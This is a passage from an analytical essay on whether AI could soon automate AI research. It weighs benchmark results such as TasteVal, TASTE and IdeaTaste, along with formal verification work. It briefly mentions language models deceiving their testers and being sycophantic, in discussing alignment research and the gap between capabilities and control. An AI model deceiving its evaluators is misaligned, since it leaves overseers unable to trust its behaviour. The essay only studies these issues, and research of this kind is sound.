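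Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The opening chapter of his and Tamay Besiroglu's 2025 interview with Patel was titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". AGI and full automation may not mean exactly the same thing, but Erdil, too, seems to expect powerful AI sooner than he did then.

Impressive proofs do little to settle this disagreement. Erdil could accept that AI will soon run experiments as well as any expert and still doubt that the gains will keep compounding on a fixed set of chips. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run is evidence of what AI can do with a lot of computing power, but to count against Erdil's view, a result would have to show AI getting much more out of the same amount.

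Another objection is that mathematics requires no contact with the physical world. AI research requires less than biology or engineering, since most of it happens on computers. But its models are meant to be useful in other people's work, so researchers need to know what that work involves. Patel replies by citing his study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, than better designs did. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. However, the study used public datasets and covered only pre-training. Teaching a model to edit video or keep accounts may well depend more on people who do those jobs.

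### Does skill at proofs carry over?

Software verification is the field closest to formal mathematics. Computer programs are exact enough that someone can state a property, such as that a program never crashes, and prove it in a language like Lean. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. People had earlier spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system.

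The seL4 team proved that its program does what a detailed specification says, whereas one of Claude's new proofs shows only that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. Even so, ability at formal proof clearly carried over to a field that has the same kind of checker. This helps AI research only partly, because a proof can establish that a program computes the loss correctly, but not that a model trained with that program will be any good.

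A field that relies on experiments instead of proofs is a better test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults of language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and measured the result on public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The agents' methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times as large, so they weren't merely exploiting quirks of the tests. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from didn't improve the results.

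The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because it sets their best methods against those of people who had at most a working day. But the agents still did well at actual AI research, where they had noisy measurements instead of a formal proof checker, so a perfect checker is not necessary for doing well.

Scores on different tests also tend to rise together. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares it with a measure of how efficiently models choose experiments. Between 2023 and late 2025, efficiency doubled with every 15.7 points on the index. Since GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, it has doubled with every 4.6 points. The relationship is close within each period, although almost any two measures of AI would look related if both rose over time. The rate more than tripled between the periods, so a forecast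 based on the earlier relationship would have badly underestimated how efficiently the models of 2026 choose experiments. General ability predicts that a model will get better at research, but it has poorly predicted the size of the improvement.

Mathematical ability transfers less well to everyday work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Patel admits that a model that can solve Millennium Prize problems can't be his video editor, but his argument requires only that AI become very good at AI research, which would then produce more general models.

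### TasteVal: choosing experiments

AI researchers use "taste" to mean good judgement about which problems to work on, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal measures the last two. It has eight research tasks, including choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts.

The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment, and a separate agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 writes and runs all the experimental code. The Researcher then reads the report and decides what to try next. It can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a widely used AI chip. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same conditions with the same programming agent. Jaffe and Sherburn compare each model with the best expert attempt on each task.

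The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model reaches it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 has an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The model is compared with the best of two or three experts, which is a demanding standard but not the same as the best researcher in the world. The experts also couldn't use AI to design their experiments, as they might at work.

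The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results, measured against the expert's, has doubled only every 14.6 months and hasn't accelerated. These rates can differ because scores rise slowly towards the end of a run. Suppose an expert needs 20 hours to get 90% of the way to a final score and another 20 for the last 10%. A model that is only slightly better at every stage may reach the same final score in half the time. People who take the three-month doubling to mean that results become twice as good every three months will expect far too much. But if the supply of chips limits research, as Erdil's argument suggests, the faster trend is the relevant one for his disagreement with Kokotajlo.

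Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from Kokotajlo's organization. The chance that better taste alone would be enough for runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. The extrapolation assumes that taste improves as fast in the large, parallel experiments of a leading lab as it does on one chip with quick, reliable scores.

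The records of the runs show weaknesses that can't be seen in the average. In the strongest human runs, people first measured how much scores vary by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it was more likely to be misled by chance differences like the 0.9 points in the example above.

TasteVal found no truly new ideas in the models' work. Another model sorted 540 of their submissions by originality. Most adjusted a known recipe or combined published methods, some changed a published method in an important way, and none contained a component missing from the literature. A search through about 1,600 more experiments from the best runs found no such component either. The human experts' submissions also had none, so this isn't evidence that people would have done better. The result fits Patel's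 picture, in which patiently recombining known methods is enough for a lot of progress. But if progress starts to require new ideas, TasteVal offers no evidence that models can supply them.

### TASTE: judging proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark with almost the same name, gave a very different result. It tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs on which the researchers were confident. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the benchmark's answers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

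Fable 5 got about 55 of the 92 pairs right (60 percent), compared with 46 for guessing and 71 for a human. With so few pairs, luck can easily move a score by five percentage points, so Fable 5 was probably better than guessing, though not by much, and clearly worse than people.

### How both results can be right

TasteVal and TASTE measure different abilities. In TasteVal, someone else has chosen the problem and how to score it, and a Researcher that makes a bad guess finds out from the next report. In TASTE, the model judges a plan before anyone has tried it and gets no experimental results to correct its judgement. TasteVal scores outcomes, while TASTE scores agreement with experts, who may be wrong.

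The difference seems to depend on whether the model can find out how well it is doing. The subject is an unlikely explanation, even though TASTE concerns AI safety and most of TasteVal doesn't, because Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents also worked on safety and beat experienced researchers when a benchmark judged the result.

TasteVal includes a partial test of this. In versions of four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the data for checking progress, so the Researcher had to guess what a good result would be. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. If the drops are real, withholding the score reduces a model's multiplier by about half, a substantial loss, though far from a total one. The experts had worked with the score, so the models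 would do better in a comparison with experts who also lacked it.

Similarly, in political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, found almost the reverse of Hall and Myers's result. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025, had them write over 90,000 proposals, and compared these with what researchers in four fields published in 2026. The models matched people in the broad directions they chose but fell far behind in the concrete approaches. This may be because the benchmark rewards resemblance to what people went on to do, so a good method that nobody published counts as a miss. The models also couldn't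 test their ideas, and testing helps most with concrete approaches.

### Which parts of AI research resemble formal proof

The table sorts common kinds of AI research by how people find out whether the work succeeded.

| Kind of work | How one checks it | Resemblance to formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| Making a program faster without changing its output | Tests or a proof, plus a timer | Very close |
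| Improving the training of a small model | A score within hours, with some random variation | Close, if the agent repeats its runs |
| Reducing a known fault, such as sycophancy | Benchmarks that may miss part of the problem | Partial |
| Showing that a method also works in the largest models | A very expensive training run | Weak, since a lab can afford few attempts |
| Designing a measure of something vague, such as honesty | Experts' judgement and later experience | Very weak |
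| Choosing what to work on | Results that may take years | Very weak |

Patel's argument is convincing for the first two rows, and the benchmark results support it for the third. In the post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the pseudonymous frmsaul (2026) suggests dividing the work accordingly, with AI doing "number-go-up tasks", whose results anyone can measure, and people deciding which numbers are worth raising. This could speed up research a great deal, but it would fall well short of Clark's forecast, which leaves no work for people.

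The answer also depends on the kind of AI research. A lab that wants a more capable model can make a lot of progress in the upper rows. Much of the work of making a model safe is in the lower rows, such as finding out whether a model is deceiving its testers in a way that no benchmark covers. If AI speeds up work in the upper rows first, capabilities may advance faster than the means of controlling them.

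### Results that would count against each side

The outcome of the debate would be only moderate evidence. Erdil gives AI better than any human expert before 2029 a chance of about 20%, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. If it happened, the odds would shift towards Kokotajlo by a factor of at least 2.5, and if it didn't, they would shift towards Erdil by a factor of at least 1.6. Erdil also predicts for 2027 that AI will beat any video game on the online store Steam and that robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. These predictions don't help much either, since they could come true with or without runaway progress.

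More specific results would be more useful, and some of them could come within a year:

- **Against Patel:** models keep doubling their TasteVal multiplier through 2027, but an outside assessment like METR's finds that labs aren't improving their models any faster. Skill at well-defined tasks would then not have been the main obstacle.
- **Against Erdil:** a lab keeps its computing power for research fixed for a year and its progress still accelerates from one quarter to the next. One fast quarter wouldn't be enough, because Erdil doubts that the gains keep compounding, not that they exist.
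- **Against the view that judgement will remain human:** models choose between untested proposals better than experts do, and later results prove the models right.

Researchers could start on the last of these now by carrying out both proposals in each of TASTE's 92 pairs and seeing which gave the better result. If the experts' favourites did better, the models' low scores would reflect poor judgement. Otherwise, TASTE would mostly have measured whether models share the experts' preferences. A fair comparison would need judges who don't know which proposal the experts preferred, and they would still have to decide what counts as a better result.
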